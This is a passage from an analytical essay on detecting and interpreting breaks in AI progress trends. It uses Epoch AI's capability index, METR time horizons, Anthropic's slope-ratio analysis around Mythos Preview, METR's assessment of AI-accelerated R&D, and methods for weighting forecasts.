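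OpenAI's release of o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 is the obvious event to test. On Epoch AI's two trend lines, the jump that day equaled about nine months of earlier progress.

The answer depends heavily on which earlier trend is used. The first three rows below compare fitted lines. The last two apply AI Impacts' formula to o1-mini's score of 136.6 and the previous record of 130.0, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet set 12 weeks earlier.

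| Earlier trend | Points a year | Points above the trend | Progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through non-reasoning records, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 9 months |
| The same without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 5 months |
| Line through all records before 12 September 2024 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.5 years |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2 years |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 4.0 | 4 months |

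A slow earlier trend makes the jump look larger because it increases the distance from the trend and makes each point count as more years of progress. The formula can therefore give strange results after a flat period. GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 1.1 points in April 2024 counts as a discontinuity of more than three years because the frontier had risen by only 0.3 points in the previous year.

AI Impacts starts a new trend after two surprisingly large gains in a row. By May, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had both beaten the slow trend, which favors the last row of the table, with its four months. Epoch AI's 2025 fit has faster growth from April 2024, and o1-mini is only 0.4 points above that trend, which would mean there was almost no jump in September.

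None of these figures is close to ten years. The jump also wouldn't count as robust, because o1-mini's score falls within Epoch AI's 90% range for the next non-reasoning record on that date, about 127 to 138.

The ten-year threshold is demanding for a field that moves this quickly. With progress at 6.4 points a year, OpenAI would have had to release a model scoring about 197 in September 2024 to meet it. More than two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Ten years is also several times the length of the ECI series before the jump, so missing the threshold doesn't make the jump unimportant.

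AI Impacts' historical cases were much larger. Among 38 technological trends, many chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, AI Impacts found ten events that produced robust discontinuities of more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. Two earlier AI trends had no substantial discontinuity. In computer chess, a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out because progress was otherwise smooth. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

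The choice of earlier trend matters for the historical cases too. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress were more common than very large jumps. They occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity of ten years or more. The closest parallel to AI in 2024 may be the land speed record. Its rate of progress changed suddenly several times, but the records came so close together that none was far ahead of the long-run average.

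## What caused the change of pace

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the faster trend, but several changes arrived with them. Epoch AI names three: companies used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models wrote out their reasoning, and each answer used more computation. Better training data for code is a fourth possible cause, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

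| Candidate cause | When progress should speed up | What should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks | Once companies use it heavily, possibly before o1 | Mathematics and code, even in models that answer without long reasoning |
| Reasoning text before the answer | September 2024 | Problems with many steps, in reasoning models only |
| More computation per answer | Whenever spending per answer rises | Scores that fall again if testers limit the spending |
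| Better data for code | Gradually, with each new training run | Code, in every kind of model |

Larger pretraining runs are a less likely cause. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 2.7 × 10^25. OpenAI's pretraining loss was also nearly flat. Training on human ratings came too early to explain the change, since OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT by January 2022.

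DeepSeek's models show how much the later stages of training can add. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, R1 is 6.6 points above the original V3 (139.7 compared with 133.1), although Epoch AI estimates that it took only 18% more computation to train. R1 also wrote long chains of reasoning, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of the reasoning. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helps separate them a little. It answers without a long reasoning stage and took slightly less computation to train than V3, but Epoch AI's December 2025 scores put it at 140.4, a point above R1. At least some of the gain therefore came from better training methods or data rather than from reasoning at answer time.

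### Why April and not September

The best-fitting breakpoint on the ECI is 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models appeared in September. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the breakpoint ends on 19 August, so imprecision in the estimate doesn't quite explain the gap.

The shape of the fitted line explains more, because Epoch AI's line can change slope but can't jump. Suppose the frontier rose 8 points a year until 12 September 2024, jumped 3 points that day, and then rose 15 points a year. Extended backward, the later line meets the earlier one 3/7 of a year before the jump, on 8 April. A forecaster who allows only a change in slope would therefore tend to date the break to the spring, months before anything changed.

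The real scores look much like this. The table compares the scores of models released after the supposed break with two lines from Epoch AI's December 2025 fit, the old trend extended at 8.3 points a year and the faster trend.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Distance from old trend | Distance from faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | +1.9 | +1.0 |
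| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | 22 October 2024 | 134.1 | +0.2 | −3.6 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | +7.1 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | 135.3 | −1.0 | −6.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.2 | +0.4 | −6.0 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro is the only non-reasoning model on the faster trend. The other non-reasoning models stayed within 2 points of the old trend, while the reasoning models rose further above it. Non-reasoning models gained almost 11 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, but this exceeded the old trend's 8 points a year mainly because Claude 3 Opus started about 2 points below that trend.

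METR's time horizons are harder to reconcile with a September break. In Epoch AI's copy of the original data, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes in June, and its October update reached 29.6. Over that period, the horizon doubled every 107 days on average, about the same as METR's figure for all leading models since the start of 2024. The October model's horizon was longer than o1-preview's 22.2 minutes, although their intervals overlap heavily. GPT-4o's November version had a horizon of only 9.2 minutes, so this early improvement did not extend to every company.

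Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming for its time, and some observers inferred that Anthropic had already trained it with reinforcement learning on code. If so, reinforcement learning began to raise time horizons before any model wrote long chains of reasoning. Better code data would have raised scores in the same way, so outsiders can't tell from scores which was responsible. The model barely stands out on the ECI, perhaps because the index covers many subjects besides programming.

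### One speedup at two companies

nostalgebraist attributes the industry's break in 2024 to OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled as its models took over the frontier. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic had been a little quicker than OpenAI before either break, so it was quicker again after both, and its models became the frontier in turn.

People usually attribute the 2024 break to reinforcement learning for reasoning and the 2025 break to coding agents that speed up AI research. nostalgebraist doubts that the causes differ. If the industry had doubled its pace twice, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it originally did. Instead, each company sped up once, by a similar factor, with roughly linear progress before and after. Anthropic's break could therefore be the same reinforcement-learning speedup, a year late. nostalgebraist concedes that the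 Anthropic data are sparse and noisy.

The faster pace reached much of the industry, not only OpenAI, though Anthropic looks more like an exception. OpenAI set six of the eight ECI records from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, but removing all its models from Epoch AI's December 2025 scores leaves the bend almost unchanged. With the break fixed at 8 April 2024, the best score among all other companies rose 8.3 points a year before it and 15.9 after, compared with 8.3 and 15.5 when OpenAI is included. Catching up with GPT-4 can't explain the acceleration, because Claude 3 Opus had already caught up by February 2024. Google, DeepSeek and xAI all set records in the series without OpenAI.

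Anthropic's pace did not change when it released its first reasoning model, which fits poorly with a simple version of the reinforcement-learning explanation. nostalgebraist's account holds only if the scale of the training matters and Anthropic started early but spent heavily only later.

The fourfold argument also depends on the choice of scores. Anthropic's best public score rose about 22 points a year after late 2025, or 2.7 times the frontier's pace before April 2024. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's models, which includes unreleased ones, and cites a trend of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index. If the two scales are comparable, that is 3.5 times the old pace, which is close to four. Among Anthropic's models alone, though, both sets of scores still fit a single, roughly twofold speedup.

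Anthropic's break has several competing explanations. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labor alone makes research on algorithms 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, while doubling computing power as well makes it twice as fast. dprkay suspects a jump from the larger Mythos models and a slope about 1.6 times as steep.

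Future scores could help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic got a one-time speedup from reinforcement learning, its line should stay roughly straight or flatten. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve.

### Spending more on each answer

The philosopher Toby Ord treats reinforcement learning mainly as a way for models to make good use of much more computation per answer. If he is right, recent progress would be expensive to repeat, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question.

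The first reasoning models give this argument some support. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, reports that reasoning improved performance on three mathematics and science benchmarks as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would. If training computation grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. But by one estimate, the chains of thought behind such gains were about 30 times as long.

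Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that the cost of an answer can rise simply because models are doing bigger tasks. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. An old model does a one-hour task for $3, and a new one does an eight-hour task for $24. The new model costs eight times as much per task, but both cost 3% of what the person would. If the new model cost $240 instead, that would be 30%, and another such increase could make it more expensive than the person.

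Redwood Research expects the computation a model needs to grow roughly in proportion to task length up to some point. Beyond that point it grows faster, and doubling the task length might take eight times as much computation. A better model can extend the proportional range. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, with the exception of the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

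Its graphs used invented data, but a later analysis of METR's records points to the same conclusion. On tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, successful attempts typically cost about 3% as much as a person would, with no upward trend across models. When the analyst counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons still doubled about every three months. The 3% figure would be too low if models succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for their length, which is possible, but this affects the trend less than the level.

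o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive than other models at 80% reliability. Spending per answer could therefore explain part of the jump that arrived with them. It is a poor explanation for the steeper slope that followed, because later models did longer tasks without taking a larger share of the human cost.

### Could AI have sped up its own development in 2024?

AI assistance is a plausible cause of the 2026 speedup, but it was probably too weak in 2024 to explain the change that year. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that even at the start of 2026, AI made research engineering at AI companies only about 1.4 times as fast. If every part of the researchers' work had sped up that much, Greenblatt's formula would give a 14% increase in overall progress.

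Under the same formula, AI could have caused the 2024 break, a 1.85-fold speedup in overall progress, only by making research labor about 4.5 times as productive. But in early 2025, experienced programmers in METR's study took longer on tasks when they could use AI. Even in the spring of 2026, Todd thought the productivity gains were probably too small for a large acceleration.

### A lasting change or a one-time gain

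If reinforcement learning caused the faster pace, the speedup could be temporary. Companies initially used little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power grew. They could no longer do so once it took up a large share of training.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that total training computation grows fourfold a year and that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation adds 5 points to an index.

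| Year | Share spent on reinforcement learning | Growth in reinforcement learning | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises from 1% to 10% | 40x | 8.0 |
| 2 | Rises from 10% to 50% | 20x | 6.5 |
| 3 | Stays at 50% | 4x | 3.0 |

After the second year, progress slows even though the method works as well as before. The result is a jump in level spread over two years, which looks like a change in slope while it lasts. The models keep their gains. For example, if time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about 11 times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

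In its notes on training, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much computation as pretraining. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, it assumes a figure between 10% and the 100% implied by one of xAI's launch slides. Yet Grok 4 scored only 0.7 points above o3. This is weak evidence because the models come from different companies, but it suggests that large increases in computation for reinforcement learning were already bringing only modest gains.

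Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reached a similar view that August. He had thought a huge increase in reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps. At the end of the year, *AI in 2025* predicted that further reinforcement learning would help less than it had that year, because the method was inefficient. Some forecasters expected the old pace to return in 2026 or 2027.

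It did not return in 2026. Epoch AI found that the frontier kept rising linearly, at 14 points a year, through the end of the data it published that September. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the best score rose at about 21 points a year, though that figure is slightly uncertain because Epoch AI changed its scoring method.

The forecast could still have been right that gains from reinforcement learning would fade in early 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster at that time, and AI assistance was improving too, so these newer sources of progress may have replaced those gains without leaving a dip in the index. dprkay thinks that reinforcement learning's share of training computation is now very high and may be impossible to double again. If so, reinforcement learning can grow further only through larger computing budgets, and the faster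 pace of 2024 will last only if something else keeps contributing.

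## Judging a break from the newest few models

Epoch AI identified the 2024 break twenty months after its estimated date. By then, the frontier series included eleven models released after the breakpoint, enough to measure the new slope fairly well. Someone who announces a break within weeks has only one or two models from which to estimate the new slope.

Suppose each model's score is typically off by 1.5 points. If a forecaster calculates a slope from two models released 18 months apart, the typical error in the slope is 1.5 × √2 / 1.5, or 1.4 points a year. If the models are two months apart, the error is 12.7 points a year, about as large as the growth rate.

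With a short series, forecasters also can't tell a jump in level from a change in slope. If the only model since the supposed break scores 6 points above the old line, a 6-point jump and a steeper slope both fit it exactly. With two models, some combination of a jump and a new slope fits both scores exactly, whatever they are, so forecasters need at least a third model to test that combination.

Statisticians therefore keep possible breakpoints away from the ends of a series. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) leaves the first and last tenth out of its search for a break, as Epoch AI did, and advises caution when the estimated break is close to either end.

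### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses the same equation as Epoch AI's index (ECI), with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests and models connect the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

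To look for an acceleration, Anthropic kept only the Claude models that set a new record, each at its best settings. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted a line to the models on each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The table shows the two extremes.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
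|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The early slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the late slopes. With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model. The two came out 61 days apart, so each extra point on Mythos Preview's score adds 6 points a year to the late slope. With the break at Opus 4.5, the gain is spread over 134 days and Opus 4.6 also affects the line, so each extra point adds only 2 to 3 points a year.

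Leaving out the last tenth of the series would have removed the higher figure. In a series of two to three years, the last tenth is the final two and a half to three and a half months, which includes the release of Opus 4.6 but not Opus 4.5.

Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It described Mythos Preview's error bars as quite large, but the true uncertainty is probably larger, because refits that share most of their data understate it. Anthropic also warned that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score.

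### Human research, catching up or a larger model

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but did not attribute this to AI. It interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that the Claude models available at the time had not helped them much. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and the hardest to support in public, because the details are confidential.

The slope up to Mythos Preview can only reflect help from earlier, weaker models. Any contribution from Mythos Preview itself would appear in the slope of its successors, so a company can't use the slope ratio as a warning about the model it has just built.

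The question mattered because AI doubling the pace of progress would have crossed the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross it, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Ramez Naam, who later criticized METR's time horizons, argued that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. When he converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale, their rise looked less impressive. A company that is catching up can improve faster without any change in the industry's frontier. But the conversion is uncertain. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, reports that Claude 3 Opus's score on Naam's graph differed from its public score, though most of the other points matched.

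Catching up is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's later gains, because its later models set new records on the public ECI. A company that has already passed its rivals can't make further gains by catching up to them.

Ryan Greenblatt offered a different explanation, speculating that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining and that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 operations to train. If that guess and the limit given by Anthropic's chief architect are both right, Mythos Preview used at least ten times as much computation as most Claude models released in 2026. A company can gain a lot from its first model in a larger size class, but it can't do that again every two months. According to the analysis of the Mythos Preview results, however, 10^27 operations is roughly what the industry's long-run trend predicts for that date.

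### What Opus 4.7 added

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In its documentation for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that pace. An earlier estimate of the slope for the same period, up to Opus 4.6, was 15.7 points a year.

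If better methods had sped up all of Anthropic's work, we would expect Opus 4.7 to score well above the old trend line. Its score fits better with a one-time gain from a larger model. But this evidence is weak, because Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview came out so close together. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview only from 24 February, which left little time to use it in building Opus 4.7.

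The slope ratio excludes Opus 4.7 because that model did not beat Mythos Preview. Keeping only models that set a record normally removes weak or outdated ones, but here it removed the most useful new observation.

A one-time jump could have produced both of the ratios in the table, so a slope ratio of 4.3 did not show that the underlying pace had changed. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year throughout, except that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. If the late line starts on the old one at Opus 4.6, it has to gain those extra 5.8 points in 61 days, which adds 34.7 points a year to the slope and gives a ratio of 3.6. If it starts at Opus 4.5, the best-fitting ratio is 1.9.

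### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic had trained several more models by the time METR published its assessment on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Redwood Research had earlier called for a third party to interview or survey Anthropic's employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

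METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was more cautious, and it would not be surprised if the figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

With the extra months, forecasters can compare explanations that looked the same in April. The table extends each one by half a year, assuming an old slope of 13.6 points a year.

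| Explanation | Points above the old line, April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Jump, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| Steeper slope since Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 13.7 |
| Steeper slope since Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 23.2 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 implies that the models were about 12 points above the old line after a year. That is between the middle two rows and far from the first and last.

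METR's interval alone barely excludes a jump. Fitting one steeper line to a year of steady progress with a 5.8-point jump halfway through gives a slope ratio of about 1.5, the bottom of that interval. Anthropic's unreleased models provide stronger evidence against a jump. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could support a step at Mythos Preview with otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models rule this out because scores kept climbing faster afterward. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

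Adding internal models could also exaggerate the change. A public model is usually dated from its release, but an internal one may be dated from when staff first used it. If a model is dated two months before it would have been released, that alone puts it 2.3 points further above the old line. If internal models appear only at the recent end of the graph, the new slope would then look steeper than it is.

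METR found a lower speedup, 1.4, across all developers' models and gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration comes from an error in the baseline.

### What METR could not show or check

METR reported that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment on this evidence, which could distinguish a lasting speedup from a temporary one.

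METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself lists reasons why the true speedup could be smaller, including an unusually slow historical baseline and causes other than AI. It notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Its estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on them tracks broader real-world ability.

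METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the start in late 2025, but attributes most of the current speedup to AI. The published evidence supports that attribution less well than the rest of METR's account, because benchmark scores can't show who or what produced an improvement. For example, nostalgebraist reads the same break as OpenAI's 2024 speedup reaching Anthropic late.

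Cotra tested the AI explanation by estimating how much researchers' labor would have to speed up to double the pace of progress. A formula much like Greenblatt's gives a speedup of 4 to 9 times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that a speedup of about 10 times is needed today. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

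That match is weaker than it looks, because programmers have overestimated their own gains before. But Cotra's argument still helps in judging a break, because it implies that a steeper slope will last only if the help AI gives researchers keeps growing. With a fixed amount of help, progress would speed up at first and then slow down as ideas became harder to find, which on a graph would end up looking much like a level jump.

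METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So even observers with access to private data could not say clearly whether, more than three months earlier, the company had passed a threshold defined by the pace of progress.

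### An outsider redraws the graph

The writer dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's public AECI graph with different models and trend lines. dprkay expected a substantial jump at Mythos Preview and a moderate acceleration afterward, as Anthropic's researchers began to use the model. A graph with both features matched the data well. Its slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before, while METR got 1.9 by fitting a change in slope without a jump. On this reading, the jump accounts for roughly 30% of the apparent increase in pace.

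METR rejects a jump on its own, but its argument does not rule out a jump combined with a steeper slope. Epoch AI found that combination in the 2024 data, so it is a natural candidate for 2026 too.

One objection to dprkay's graph is that a new research tool doesn't improve models on the day it arrives. Researchers have to learn to use it, and their next model takes time to train. dprkay therefore tried a version in which the slope changes ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview. That raised the later slope only slightly, to 1.69 times the old one, though the data can't determine how long the delay is.

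The graph also has fewer independent observations than points. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them. dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model. Such a pair provides little more evidence about the trend than one model does, but a standard formula would count it as two independent observations.

Without the larger Mythos models, dprkay's recent trend for Anthropic is 34.8 points a year, steeper than the Mythos models' 27 to 29. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller models would eventually overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be catching up because Anthropic can now train them on the larger models' output, a technique called distillation. dprkay considers this only a partial explanation, since the newest Opus model is already close to the Mythos line.

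METR's statement about training compute complicates the case for a jump. If Mythos Preview used no more computation than the trend predicted, its size alone can't explain why it was so much better than Opus 4.7. dprkay suggests that Opus 4.7 and its successor may instead have used less computation than the trend predicted. Better methods could then have made up for the shortfall, so Opus 4.7's place on the old capability trend would not show that methods had improved at the old pace.

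dprkay's tentative conclusion is that Anthropic is now moving at about twice its old pace, but that the figure for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5. The trend would then be a series of lines, each steeper than the last, not one clean break. dprkay also allows that the apparent pattern could be noise, given the size of the error bars.

### A better-supported break in TasteVal

TasteVal, the test of how well models design AI experiments, gives stronger statistical evidence of a recent break. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on eight research tasks, allowing up to 40 hours of computing on one chip for each attempt.

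Their main measure, the compute multiplier, compares a model with the best human expert on each task. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. It rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a Chow test at every model release date with at least three models on either side, rather than picking a date because of a striking release, and corrected for testing many dates. They found a break at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A steady trend would produce such a strong result less than 0.1% of the time. At least seven of the tested models were released then or later, compared with one model after the breakpoint used for Anthropic's ratio of 4.3.

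| | Doubling time of the compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 14.0 months | 6.6–54 months |
| After the break | 3.0 months | 1.7–5.0 months |

The two intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that the pace changed. The central estimates imply a 4.7-fold speedup, but the old rate is so poorly measured that the true figure could be far smaller or larger. The newer trend has the narrower interval here, so the latest part of a series isn't always the least certain.

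Jaffe and Sherburn measure older models against GPT-4 and newer ones against references from 2026. Switching references could put a bend in the scale, but they compare each model with the reference closest to its release date, so the switch falls around the start of 2025, roughly a year before the break.

A more serious problem is that the models' final scores show no clear break. They doubled relative to the expert's about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Steady growth may explain both results. Suppose the score rises with the logarithm of computing time during an attempt. The logarithm of the compute multiplier then depends on the difference between the model's score and the expert's. If scores grow exponentially, the multiplier's growth rate also doubles every 14.6 months. From GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, that rate would rise about sixfold without a break.

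Like Epoch AI's first test, the Chow test can't distinguish this steepening curve from a sudden break. Jaffe and Sherburn have strong evidence that progress on their main measure sped up, but weaker evidence for a particular date.

The break date in TasteVal is at least close to two others. METR measures Anthropic's faster pace from October 2025, and Cotra and Denain put the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss in February 2026. But Anthropic and OpenAI built most of the recent models in TasteVal, so the three dates are not independent evidence of a single break.

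### A procedure for the next claim

1. Fit the old trend without the model that prompted the claim, and record when the trend begins. Express the new model's lead as months of earlier progress.

2. Compare the lead with the uncertainty in the new score and the scatter of earlier models around the line. If it isn't clearly larger, wait for more results.

3. Don't report a new slope until at least three models have followed the breakpoint. Test every eligible date and use the stricter threshold for a search.

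4. Write down what a jump, a steeper slope and a combination of the two each predict for the next releases. In the Mythos example, the jump and the slope dating from Opus 4.5 diverge by 1.3 points a month. If scores are typically off by 1.5 points, a single new model needs a little over two months to show a gap of twice that error. Separating the same slope from the combination takes about five months.

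5. Check models that didn't set a record, especially those of the same size as earlier ones. Opus 4.7 provided more information about the shape of the change than another refit of the line to Mythos Preview could have done.

6. Repeat the test with other companies' models and with a measure that uses different tasks. Choose the date for the final comparison before those results arrive.

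## What a break does to a forecast

A forecaster who extends a trend has to choose which years to fit. Because of the 2024 break, that choice can move a forecast by more than a year. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025. Suppose we want to know when a model will reach 167 hours, or a month of human work. If growth stays exponential, the formula is

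months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Going from 5 to 167 hours takes about five doublings. The table uses doubling times from METR's data, rounded to 7 months for models since 2019 and to 4 or 3.5 months for models since 2024. The last column extends the forecast to 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Doubling time | Months to 167 hours | Date | Months to 2,000 hours |
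|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 | November 2028 | 61 |
| 4 months | 20 | Late July 2027 | 35 |
| 3.5 months | 18 | May 2027 | 30 |

The starting horizon matters less than the trend. If the true horizon was 2.5 hours instead of 5, the forecast date would be one doubling time later, or at most seven months. Requiring 80% reliability makes the starting horizon four to six times shorter. That adds 14 to 18 months to the forecast if horizons double every seven months, and 8 to 10 months if they double every four.

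### The long trend or the recent one

The long trend includes more models and several changes of method, so a single outlier or a brief burst of progress affects it less. The recent trend is more relevant if the methods behind progress have changed, because the older data then come from a process that has ended. A compromise is to fit an intermediate period, such as models since 2023, for which METR's revised suite gives a doubling time of 131 days. At that rate, the 167-hour milestone is about 22 months away.

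Forecasting from the recent four-month doubling time would have been more accurate in 2025 than using the seven-month one. On METR's original suite, OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024. If the frontier horizon had doubled every seven months from there, it would have been 2.0 hours when Opus 4.5 was released 11 months later. Doubling every four months would have made it 4.6 hours. Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.8 hours. This is only one test, and it doesn't show that the faster pace will last.

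The choice of trend also matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. After three months, the four-month trend is about 25% above the seven-month trend, but after three years it is more than 14 times as high.

### A weighted forecast

A forecaster can weight both trends instead of choosing one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the break is real and, if it is, a 75% chance that the faster pace lasts until a model reaches a time horizon of 167 hours. The four-month trend then gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, and the seven-month trend gets the other 40%. The combined forecast still depends on which quantity the forecaster averages.

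| Quantity averaged | Calculation | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.6 × 20.2 + 0.4 × 35.4 | 26.3 |
| Growth rates | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.71 = 2.49 doublings a year | 24.4 |
| Horizons | Average of the two curves, in hours, reaches 167 | 22.5 |

Averaging dates gives slow growth more influence than averaging growth rates does, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time, which is the inverse of the growth rate. Cutting the growth rate from 3 doublings a year to 1.5 adds 20 months to the wait, but raising it by the same amount, to 4.5, shortens it by only 7. Averaging horizons gives fast growth more influence than averaging rates does, because the horizon soon becomes far longer under fast growth than under slow growth.

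The average date is the expected waiting time if one of the two trends is correct and we don't know which. The average growth rate applies if progress alternates between the two paces and spends 60% of the time at the faster one. If only one trend is correct, neither average gives a likely date, because the milestone arrives after about 20 months or about 35. Reporting those two dates with their probabilities is more informative.

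This example also treats a temporary speedup as if it had already ended. If the faster pace lasts one more year before growth returns to the old rate, the milestone is about 26 months away. Giving that case its own 20% weight lowers the average wait from 26.3 to 24.5 months.

### Timeline models

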